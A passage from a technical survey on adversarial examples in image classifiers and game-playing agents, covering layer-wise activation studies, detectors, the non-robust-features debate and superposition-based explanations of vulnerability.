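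An attack that accepts any wrong label can send many images to a few classes and none to others. Su and colleagues therefore ran a targeted version that pushed images of each class towards the next class in a circle. Every attack succeeded, and the averages of the attacked images were separated by nearly the same equal angles as those of ordinary images.

These results describe averages, but individual images can behave differently. For example, the codes (3, 4) and (3, −4) average to (3, 0), which points along the first axis, although each code lies 53 degrees away from it. Su and colleagues found that attacked images were more scattered around their averages than ordinary ones, so the attack gives a group the right average direction without making every image typical of the class.

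The leap also happens late in the network. In the early layers, attacked images clustered by their true class as much as ordinary images did. This is consistent with the nearest-average rule still assigning roughly 40% of them correctly there. Early layers separate the classes less well even without an attack, so the attack may not have caused all of the rule's errors.

After adversarial training, attacks on the training images no longer moved their activations to those of the wrong class. Activations for attacked and ordinary images of a class clustered around the same average, though those for attacked images were more spread out. TRADES, another robust training method, did not produce such tight clusters, so networks can resist attacks without them.

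### Where the image changes sides

Instead of comparing an attacked image with each class, researchers can compare it with its own original and see where the two separate. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured how much the difference grows from one layer to the next. If *z_k* and *z_k*′ are the codes of the original and altered images at layer *k*, which has *D_k* units, then

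*d_k* = ‖*z_k*′ − *z_k*‖² / *D_k*, and *A_k* = *d*_*k*+1 / *d_k*.

If *d* is 0.010, 0.012, 0.015 and 0.300 at four successive layers, the growth factors *A* are 1.2, 1.25 and 20, so nearly all the growth happens in the last step. Harmless changes to an image set the limit for normal growth at each step. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at some step, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. On average, the largest growth factor made up 70% of the total.

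A sudden separation fits the idea of a leap, but it doesn't show where the image's code ends up. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues, writing in *ERCIM News*, describe a method that tracks this by measuring, at each layer, the distance from an image's code to reference points that represent the classes in the training data. A network with ten layers and 1,000 classes would give 10,000 distances for each image. Attacked images usually strayed from the reference points, and their distances formed different patterns from those of authentic images. An unusual pattern alone doesn't show that an image came to resemble the wrong class, because an image that never comes close to any class could also produce one.

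Other tools let people examine particular cases down to individual units. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich, 2021) reduces each layer's activations to a single number and plots an image as a line across the layers. A user can see where the line for an attacked image separates from the line for its original, then open that layer and compare each unit's activations with those of the wrong class. Because thousands of activations are reduced to one number, two lines may meet where the full activations are far apart. An earlier tool the paper discusses, AEVis, extracts the units that matter most for a prediction at each layer.

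The change can be uneven across the picture as well as across the layers. Many classifiers average the codes *h_i* of *n* positions in the image before computing the class scores. For a class with weights *w_c*, this gives

⟨*w_c*, (1/*n*)Σ*h_i*⟩ = (1/*n*)Σ⟨*w_c*, *h_i*⟩,

so the score is the average of the scores that the positions would get separately. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) uses this to follow a PGD attack that aimed for the label "sombrero". Over 20 steps, the attack changed the predictions at enough positions to outweigh those that were still correct. If 30 of 49 positions favour the true class by 2 points each and the other 19 favour "sombrero" by 5, "sombrero" wins by 35 points in total. The averaged code then points towards the wrong class although most of the picture still has codes that favour the right one.

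### Detectors that look for mismatched layers

A defender can look for this unusual route even without the original image. Yun and colleagues train small networks on ordinary images to reconstruct the codes of earlier layers from the code of the last one. For an ordinary panda image, the early and late codes match, so the reconstruction is fairly accurate. For an altered panda image whose last code is close to those of gibbons, the reconstruction may give a gibbon's early code, while the actual early code is still a panda's. The detector flags images whose reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers.

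Carrara and colleagues' detector uses the trace of distances, and Papernot and McDaniel's uses low credibility. None of these methods requires the final activations to be unusual. Even when those activations are close to the wrong class, the attack can be detected because the earlier layers' activations don't match them. Attackers who know about such a detector can optimise their inputs to evade it.

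### An opponent unlike any in normal play

The clearest counter-evidence comes from simulated robots. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019) attacked networks that had learned two-player games by playing against older versions of their opponents. The attacker could control the other robot's movements but couldn't edit the victim's input. In a game where the victim has to run past a blocker, the trained attacker stayed on the ground in contorted positions and won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

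Gleave and colleagues tested whether the attacker won by obstructing the victim or by affecting what it observed. They replaced the opponent's position in the victim's input with a fixed, typical starting position. The victim then won 99% of games against the attacker, although it did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78%. The attacker's fallen robot had therefore hardly been in the way, and its effect came through the victim's observations.

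To compare the victim's activations, they joined the outputs of two layers into a list *h* of 128 numbers and recorded it over 20,000 moments of play. They then fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussian distributions to the activations recorded against one normal opponent:

*p*(*h*) = Σπ_*i* *N*(*h*; μ_*i*, Σ_*i*).

Each part of the mixture has a centre μ_*i*, a spread Σ_*i* and a weight π_*i*. A high *p*(*h*) means that the activations are typical of play against the original opponent. The attacker produced the least likely activations, slightly less likely than those produced by an opponent that moved at random. Other normal opponents mostly produced activations almost as likely as those from new games against the original opponent, except in humanoid sumo wrestling, where their activations were as unlikely as those from random movement.

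This result goes against the idea that an attack succeeds by making one familiar situation look like another. The victim didn't respond to the fallen robot as it did to a normal blocker. But the mixture describes play against one fully trained opponent, while the victim had trained against many older versions, some of which may have fallen over too. The attacked activations could resemble those from these early games, and ruling this out would require comparing them with activations from the whole of training.

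Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the defeats either. The randomly moving opponent made the victim's activations almost as unlikely as the attacker did, but won less than 1% of the games in the blocking and sumo tasks. If the victim had lost because of a default response to anything unfamiliar, it would have lost to both opponents. The attacker must have found particular positions that disrupted the victim, whether or not they resembled anything from training.

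When Gleave and colleagues trained the victim further against this attacker, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A new attacker then won at least as often as the first, but it did so by tripping the victim. The further training had apparently removed the original confusion, so the new attacker needed physical contact.

### The same measurements in vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers. They divide an image into squares and pass a code for each square, plus a summary code for the whole image, through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each code using information from the others. The model then predicts the label from the final summary code.

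Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, followed 500 altered images through a transformer with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. The summary code stayed very close to that of the original image in layers 0 to 2, moved away gradually in layers 3 to 8, and turned sharply towards that of the target image in layers 9 to 11. The attack deliberately copied the target's final code, which guaranteed the likeness at the end but did not determine when the change would happen. The change came late, as it does in convolutional networks.

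They also multiplied each unit's activation by its gradient to find the units that contributed most to the output. Among the top 2%, the share of units that were important for the altered image but not for the original rose to 60–70% in the later layers, then dropped sharply at the end. They compared these units with the original image's, not the target's, so the result shows that the attack brought different units into use but not that those units belonged to the wrong class.

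Detection results suggest that ordinary attacks also cause detectable changes inside transformers. Yun and colleagues' detector also worked on a vision transformer. *Protego* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that attacked images drew the models' attention to different regions than normal images did. For each of six attacks, its detector had a more than 95% chance of ranking a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random normal one. These results show that attacked images are unusual, but not whether they also resemble the wrong class.

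Reading out a label at every layer could help with this. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, do so by applying a transformer's final classifier to the summary code at each intermediate layer. They found that further training on blurred and noisy images made the correct label appear at an earlier layer for such images. On images attacked only through the output, the method would show where the wrong label replaces the correct one. Measuring the distance to real images of the wrong class at the same layers would show whether the activations also come to resemble that class when the label changes.

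### What to expect from the painted lines

The studies measure different things, so their results can't be combined into a single percentage for how often the resemblance occurs. For image classifiers, the evidence gives reason to expect it in the last layers after a PGD attack, but not after an attack that stops at the smallest change that causes a misclassification. In the middle layers it varies between networks, as it did between the two trained on MNIST.

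Boloor and colleagues' pictures of the painted lines' effect come from the fifth of eight convolutional layers, which is in this uncertain middle range. Like PGD, their search kept looking for larger steering errors after the car had begun to swerve, which may favour a close likeness to a familiar situation. But it used large, visible marks that may have been as unfamiliar to the driving network as a robot lying on the ground was to its opponent. The studies of other networks therefore make the left-turn explanation plausible, but they don't justify assuming it.

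## Does the attack use real features or interference between features?

When an altered photograph of a panda produces activations like those for gibbons, the alteration may have added faint patterns, invisible to people, that occur in photographs of gibbons and help to identify them. Or it may have exploited interference between features, the input properties the network represents. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions must let them overlap, so small changes to many unrelated features can add up to a false signal for "gibbon".

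Experiments support both explanations, and a single attack can work in both ways. A new network trained only on adversarial examples can learn to recognise real classes, which suggests that the adversarial changes contain real features. Interference alone can make a small network vulnerable, but nobody can yet measure how much it contributes in a large one.

### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

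Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the case for real features. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every image:

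E[min_δ *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this stricter test is a non-robust feature.

The unit that sums 1,000 weighted pixels is an example. Its total is typically about −5 or +5, so dividing by 5 gives a feature with values near −1 and +1, and the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is about 1. Changing each pixel by 0.01 can shift this feature by 2, so the worst-case average is about −1. The feature identifies ordinary images well, but an attacker can reverse its sign with changes too small to notice.

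Ordinary training does not discourage the use of such features, because it rewards anything that predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this in a simple model where each class follows a normal distribution around its own mean. If a point's measurements are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each one by μ/σ², where the measurement's mean is +μ in one class and −μ in the other, and σ² is its variance within each class.

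Suppose one measurement averages +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is more reliable, because its averages lie two standard deviations from zero instead of one. The weights are 1 and 40, so a typical image of the positive class scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. If an attacker lowers the second measurement by 0.2, the score falls to −3 and the label changes, even though the first measurement, where the difference between the classes is larger and more visible, stays the same.

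In this model, adversarial training makes the classifier treat every measurement as noisier than it is. It replaces σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ is smaller for stronger attacks. With 1/λ = 0.1, the weights of 1 and 40 become 0.84 and 0.85. The same attack then leaves the score at 0.75, so the label stays correct, but the classifier makes less use of its most reliable measurement.

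### Learning the right classes from wrong labels

To test whether real images contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that all looked mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary network on a set of labelled images.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, and make a small targeted change that leads the network to assign that class.
3. Label the altered image with the new class, so that a picture of a dog may now have the label "cat".
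4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the total Euclidean change to an image was at most 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image would shift each colour value by about 2 steps out of 255.

In one version, the new class was random. In the other, it depended on the old one, so that, for example, every dog became a "cat" and every cat a "bird". This table gives the percentage of ordinary test images that the new networks labelled correctly:

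| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, new labels fixed by the old class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is the most striking because the visible content of the training images was consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that had learned from the visible animals would classify an ordinary cat as a "bird" and score close to zero. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something from the small changes that also occurs in real cats. Changes that only exploited quirks of the original network would not have helped the new one classify ordinary images.

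In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took images much like the feature adversaries of Sabour and colleagues and gave each one its guide's label. The images still looked more like their sources, but a network trained on them did well on ordinary test images, even with a different architecture. Activations can match without any learned features, as the networks with random weights showed, but in a trained network the alteration seems to carry information about the guide's class that another network can use.

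Shared features would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks of that architecture.

### Visible features that leak into the experiment

A weakness of the version with random labels is that the attack can leave faint traces of visible features, which a new network could learn from. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Random labels remove any connection between the feature and the label, but the attack then raises the feature by 0.1 in every image labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every image labelled "dog", so the network could learn to recognise cats from it. *Robust Feature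 Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy.

The fixed labels prevent this. If every dog is labelled "cat" and every cat "dog", the feature is about −0.9 in images labelled "cat" and +0.9 in those labelled "dog", so a model that relies on it still learns the wrong answer. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain that they included fixed labels partly for this reason. The 43.7% and 64.4% are therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher figures.

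### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Some adversarial examples don't use real features of the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes an attack that fools one network without affecting others. At each step, it changes the image to lower both the target network's loss for the wrong label and the average loss of ten other networks for the correct label. This discourages changes that would push the other networks toward the wrong class.

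Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255. The table compares this attack with PGD, in percentages:

| Result | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the original network | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Transfers to a newly trained network | 52.1 | 0.8 |
| Correct labels on ordinary images after training on altered ones | 23.7 | 2.5 |
| Shifted labels on the same images | 40.4 | 75.9 |

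After training on Nakkiran's images, the new network gave the shifted labels 75.9% of the time. These are the labels a network would learn from the visible content, such as "bird" for a cat, so it had learned almost nothing useful from the perturbations. An attack can therefore produce the wrong class without adding patterns that help another network recognise that class.

The PGD column also shows that the original result depends on the set-up. The new network learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations, whereas Engstrom and colleagues report the opposite for their own images. When Nakkiran measured the perturbation by its Euclidean length instead, correct labels were slightly ahead, at 33.2% against 27.3%.

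Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also saw Nakkiran's result as further evidence for the link between transfer and learning, since networks learned least from the attack that transferred least. The result doesn't settle whether Nakkiran's images still produce activations similar to those of the wrong class in the original network. Comparing late-layer activations under the two attacks would show whether they do.

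Nakkiran also created a vulnerability in a task with no non-robust features. A network had to tell almost entirely black images from almost entirely white ones, but 10% of the training labels were wrong. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. After a ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 per pixel made it fail on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Memorising the wrong labels caused the vulnerability, so explaining it does not require faint patterns in real images or a shortage of dimensions.

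### Useful for what?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features should count as real. They note that even a meaningless mark can predict a label if it always appears with that label, and propose that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training. They tried supervised learning, which uses labels, and three methods that don't: contrastive learning, which gives two versions of the same image similar codes; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of an image; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise.

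They built one set of images from the codes of an ordinary network (non-robust features) and another from those of an adversarially trained network (robust features). They trained networks on each set in four ways, fitted a simple classifier to each network's codes, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with supervised learning but only 0.141 with diffusion.

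Li and colleagues also found that attacks transferred well between three supervised architectures, but poorly between networks with different kinds of training, even with the same architecture. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't refute it. A pattern can be a reliable sign of a cat even if it doesn't help fill in a hidden ear. The 0.307 on CIFAR-10 is also well above chance. If accuracy on natural images were 80%, guessing among ten classes would score 0.125. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) disagrees with Li and colleagues and counts these patterns as useful because they predict the labels of new natural images. On that view, people may miss them because our eyesight is too coarse, or because we can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole image.

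Both sides of this dispute accept that supervised networks respond to these patterns and that the patterns predict labels in ordinary images. They disagree about whether that is enough to call the patterns real, so the dispute matters less than it may seem to whether two situations produce similar activations in a network.

### Shared features that people can name

In some attacks, people can identify the feature that the altered image shares with the wrong class. The Activation Atlas, which researchers at Google and OpenAI published in 2019, maps the visual patterns that activate an image classifier. It suggested that the classifier treated a baseball-like pattern as evidence for a great white shark, probably because the red stitching resembles the shark's mouth and teeth. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the label changed to "great white shark".

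OpenAI's 2021 study of multimodal neurons found units in CLIP that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words. This made the network easy to fool with text. When the researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. When they drew dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, CLIP classified the poodle as a piggy bank. The word and the object activate some of the same units, so the feature they share is the concept.

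Painted lines that a driving network mistakes for a kerb would be another case of this kind, because the shared feature would be a long edge at a certain angle. Such cases show that an unrelated object can supply a familiar feature, but because the changes are large and visible, they are not evidence of whether invisible perturbations work the same way.

### How features leak into one another

The interference explanation starts from the fact that a layer with *m* units has room for only *m* directions at right angles to each other. A network can store more than *m* features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This often seems necessary. For example, ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 activations.

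Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show what overlap does to a network's readings. Suppose feature *i* has the direction **v**_*i*, of length 1, and is present to the degree *a_i*. The layer's code is the sum of all the features:

**h** = Σ *a_i* **v**_*i*.

To read feature *j*, a later layer can take the dot product of the code with **v**_*j*. Since the dot product of **v**_*j* with itself is 1, this gives

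⟨**v**_*j*, **h**⟩ = *a_j* + Σ_{*i*≠*j*} *a_i* ⟨**v**_*j*, **v**_*i*⟩.

The reading is the feature's own activation plus interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with that feature's direction. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, the dot products between them are zero and the reading is exact.

A network can represent five features in a plane, with directions 72 degrees apart. If only feature 0 is present, with a strength of 1, the readings for features 0 to 4 are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Features 1 and 4 seem partly present although they are absent. Feature 0 still has the largest reading, so the network makes no mistake.

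Superposition works well as long as few features are present at once. A network can also subtract a constant from each reading so that small false signals have no effect. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that this protects against typical interference but not against interference coordinated by an attacker. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the target's reading, though no single feature has changed much. The attacker can also exploit overlaps in the next layer, so the errors can grow with depth.

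### Finding the best perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues derive the most efficient attack for a network with two linear steps. An encoder turns the input **x** into a code **h** = *W_e* **x**, and a decoder gives each class *c* the score *z_c* = ⟨**w**_*c*, **h**⟩. The attacker tries to raise class *k*'s score above class *j*'s by adding a change **δ** of limited length to **x**.

The change moves the code by *W_e* **δ**, so the difference between the two scores, *z_k* − *z_j*, increases by

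⟨**w**_*k* − **w**_*j*, *W_e* **δ**⟩ = ⟨*W_e*ᵀ(**w**_*k* − **w**_*j*), **δ**⟩,

where *W_e*ᵀ is the transpose of the encoder, the same table of weights with rows and columns exchanged. A dot product with a vector of fixed length is largest when the two vectors point the same way. The best perturbation is therefore

**δ** ∝ *W_e*ᵀ(**w**_*k* − **w**_*j*).

In the paper's Proposition 1, the attack changes each input according to the dot product of that input's direction in the code with the difference between the two class vectors. An input that belongs to neither class still changes if its direction overlaps with that difference.

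We can use the five directions in a plane as class vectors in both the encoder and the decoder. Each input is the evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the largest input. We start from (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which belongs to class 0, and push it towards class 1. In this example, inputs can be negative.

| Input | Direction of the change | Input at the boundary | Input after twice the change |
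|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | −0.69 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Class 1 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Class 2 | 1.12 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Class 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 4 | −1.12 | −0.22 | −0.45 |

The attack changes the inputs for classes 2 and 4 the most, though neither is the source or the target, and these changes account for 72% of the shift in the score difference. A change of total length 0.37 makes the scores of classes 0 and 1 equal, and going any further makes the network choose class 1. The true class is still clearly 0, with an input of 0.86 compared with 0.14 for class 1.

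With five vectors at right angles, the best attack changes only inputs 0 and 1. It needs a length of 0.71, which makes both inputs 0.5, so the true class is also tied. The network changes its answer only when the correct answer changes, so it has no adversarial examples of this kind.

Interference still helps the attacker if inputs can't go below zero. Input 4 then stays at 0, and the boundary is 0.47 away instead of 0.37, which is still much closer than 0.71.

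At twice the length, the code is exactly **v**₁, which is also the code of the pure class 1 input (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The decoder therefore can't distinguish the two inputs, even though the altered one has much more evidence for class 0 than for class 1. Besides pushing a score over a threshold, interference can give one input the complete internal code of another.

The arrangement of the vectors matters as well as their number. Suppose three classes have vectors in the same plane, with the vectors for classes 1 and 2 at right angles. If the third vector lies midway between them, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the third input unchanged. If we turn the third vector by 90 degrees, away from class 2, the best attack changes the third input the most.

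### Testing the formula

Stevinson and colleagues first tested the formula on an artificial task, where they could compute the true class after every attack. Their small networks had to represent the evidence for many classes in a layer with fewer units than classes. They ran PGD, which doesn't use the formula, and measured the cosine similarity between its perturbations and those the formula predicted. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes and 2 units, 0.96 with 30 classes and 10 units, and 0.92 with 90 classes and 30 units. For random directions it was about 0.

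They then varied the degree of superposition. With 2 units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for 2 classes to 11.1% for 8. With 5 units, it fell from 92.0% for 5 classes to 33.5% for 20. In a separate test with as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful adversarial examples. Superposition therefore causes the vulnerability in this setting.

The formula also predicts when attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all of a network's vectors together leaves their dot products unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. The data determines whether separately trained networks end up with similar arrangements of vectors. When the inputs for different classes were unrelated, the arrangements varied and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When certain pairs of classes tended to be active together, the rate rose to 33%. When the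 classes were ordered in a ring and each tended to be active with its neighbours, the arrangements became nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

### The predicted pattern in image classifiers

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For an attack from class *s* to class *t*, the class vectors predict how much each other class *c* should gain or lose:

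*r_c* = ⟨**w**_*c*, **w**_*t* − **w**_*s*⟩.

They compared this with how strongly the actual pixel changes pushed each class score, according to its gradient. They left out the source and target classes, because any successful attack has to affect those two in the predicted way. In one example, an attack that changed the predicted class from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

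These are the results for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 steps out of 255:

| Units in the narrow layer | Correlation with the prediction | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

The pattern was strongest in the narrowest layers, as the theory predicts, and the researchers found the same trend on three other image datasets and in two other architectures. The pattern can also appear in networks without a narrow layer. In these networks, stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions that the codes effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

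Part of the correlation is hard to avoid, however, because with two units, all ten class scores depend on the same two numbers. Any attack that raises the target's score above the source's must move those numbers at least partly in the predicted direction, and this largely determines what happens to the other classes. The correlation of 0.89 therefore shows that the geometry shapes the attack, but not that the network would have been safe without that geometry.

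The last column of the table suggests it would not. Widening the layer from two units to ten removed most of the interference between class vectors, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability isn't simply due to low capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images improved with width. The figures also show that overlap between class vectors was not the network's main weakness. That weakness may have come from superposition in earlier layers, non-robust features, or something else.

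In a further test, the researchers started from a transformer pretrained on millions of other images. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its class vectors spread out at roughly equal angles, as in neural collapse. With equal lengths and equal angles, **w**_*c* has the same dot product with **w**_*t* as with **w**_*s*, so *r_c* is zero for every other class. The class vectors then predict no side effects, and any interference that helps an attacker must come from unlabeled features in earlier layers.

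### From toy networks to ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis approached the question from both directions, by changing superposition to see what happened to robustness and by changing robustness to see what happened to superposition. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 units and then tries to reconstruct them:

**x**′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W***x** + **b**),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. When most features are usually absent, the network learns to store more of them. Since each stored feature has a vector of length about 1, adding up the squared weights gives a rough count of the stored features, and dividing by the number of units gives the features per dimension. If 60 features share the 20 units, for example, the result is 3.

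The researchers trained 30 such networks on data in which features were present between 10% and 100% of the time. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable to small attacks, but vulnerability dipped when the network stored features in opposite pairs. This again suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the two networks the researchers compared in detail, average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

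Nobody has a complete list of a real image classifier's features, so they can't be counted this way. For ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features and reconstruct each activation pattern from only a few of them. If a layer stores more features in superposition, its activations should be harder to reconstruct. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, and the researchers knew of no explanation other than less superposition.

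Under the real-feature explanation, adversarial training teaches a network to ignore non-robust features. Its layers then have fewer features to store, so superposition decreases and the reconstruction improves. The network would be robust because it no longer relied on fragile patterns, and the drop in superposition would be a side effect.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the dictionary features that were active for each image. In the last stage of ResNet18, the average rose from 126 for ordinary images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the single-step fast gradient sign method. Attacks that exploit interference should activate many features, so the PGD figure fits their explanation. But the autoencoders had learned to reconstruct the activations of ordinary images, and they might need more features for any activations unlike those. The small increase under the single-step method is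 harder to interpret, because that attack may just be less effective.

Both teams acknowledge limits to this evidence. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in an ordinary trained network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network robust. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient, but not necessary, for adversarial vulnerability. Nakkiran's black and white images are an example of a vulnerability that doesn't need superposition.

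### Where the predictions differ

Suppose most adversarial examples depended on only one of the two causes. Some experiments would then come out differently:

| Experiment | If non-robust features are the main cause | If interference is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Give every layer enough dimensions to keep its features apart | Small attacks still work | Attacks need much larger changes |
| Train a network with a different arrangement of features on altered, relabelled images | It still learns the target classes | It mostly learns the visible content |
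| Look at which features an attack changes | Mostly features typical of the target class | Many features unrelated to the target class |
| Remove non-robust patterns from the data but keep the crowding | Attacks become much harder | Attacks still work |

Researchers have done only parts of these experiments. Stevinson and colleagues widened the last layer but not the earlier ones, where most of the crowding may be. Ilyas and colleagues trained different architectures on relabelled images but did not check whether the networks arranged their features differently. In the third test, an attack on an image of a truck did affect "horse" and "ship", though part of that effect came from forcing ten classes through a few units.

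The last experiment is difficult because one change to the data can affect both causes. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt training images from a robust network's codes to remove non-robust features, and ordinary training on these images gave a partly robust network. But removing features also leaves fewer patterns to learn, which reduces crowding. Li and colleagues later found that networks trained on such images had only limited resistance to a stronger set of attacks.

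### Can both be true?

The definition of a non-robust feature covers both real features and interference. Suppose *f* is a robust feature, such as an animal's overall shape, and *g* is a pattern that never varies in natural images. The combination *f* + 100*g* predicts the label as well as *f* does, but a tiny change to *g* can reverse the prediction. The combination therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though *g* alone has no predictive value. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs features contaminated in this way. Feature readings in a network with superposition are similar, since each combines a real feature with interference from the features that overlap it.

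Engstrom and colleagues argue that contaminated features can't explain the relabelling experiment. An attack on *f* + 100*g* would change only the useless part, *g*, so the images would still show the original animal's shape but carry the wrong label. A network trained on them would fail on ordinary images, but theirs did not.

Interference differs from this example because the overlapping features are useful. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn about ordinary images from adversarial examples because those examples contain interfering combinations of useful features. They did not test this explanation.

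The five-vector example shows how the fixed-label result could arise without any non-robust pattern in the data. Changing a class 0 input by twice the amount needed to reach the boundary gives it the code **v**₁. Suppose we label this altered input "class 1", do the same for every other class, and train a new decoder on the same encoder. The decoder learns to map **v**₁ to class 1, so it labels an ordinary class 1 input correctly, even though the only training example with that label visibly belonged to class 0.

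But it works only if the new network arranges its features the same way. A linear network that kept the five inputs at right angles would represent the altered input labelled "class 1" mostly as class 0. It would learn the shifted labels and get ordinary images wrong, like the networks trained on Nakkiran's images. This version of the interference explanation also predicts that a network trained on attacks that don't transfer should not learn to classify ordinary images, which is what Nakkiran found.

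The relabelling experiment can't distinguish the two explanations without also measuring how the new network arranges its features. If the new network learns the target classes even when its arrangement clearly differs from the original network's, the perturbations must contain patterns that are useful on their own. Interference could explain much of the result if the new network learns those classes only when the arrangements match.

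Real features and interference can also reinforce each other. A network that relies on many faint patterns has to represent them all, which leaves less room to keep its features separate. An attacker can then add a faint pattern typical of gibbons to a panda photograph and raise the "gibbon" activation further by changing unrelated features that overlap with it.

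## Why can images that look nothing alike share an internal code?

An image classifier turns an image into a much smaller set of numbers, so many different images must produce the same numbers. This helps when the images differ only in lighting or in where an animal is standing, but trained networks also ignore differences that matter to people. In many networks, a picture that looks like noise can produce almost the same numbers in the late layers as a photograph of a familiar object. Adversarial training makes such pictures easier for people to recognise, but still harder than photographs.

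### Too sensitive and too insensitive at once

Suppose an attacker slightly alters a photograph of a car so that its code matches that of a dog, as in the feature adversaries of Sabour and colleagues. The network is too sensitive to the alteration, because a tiny change has given the car a completely different code. It is also too insensitive to the differences between the altered car and the dog, because it gives the same code to two pictures that look nothing alike. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that one image can be an example of both errors, depending on which image we compare it with. They call an altered image an invariance-based adversarial example if the change affects what a person would call it but leaves the network's response the same. Islam and colleagues showed that newer models have the same problem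 by copying codes in a vision transformer.

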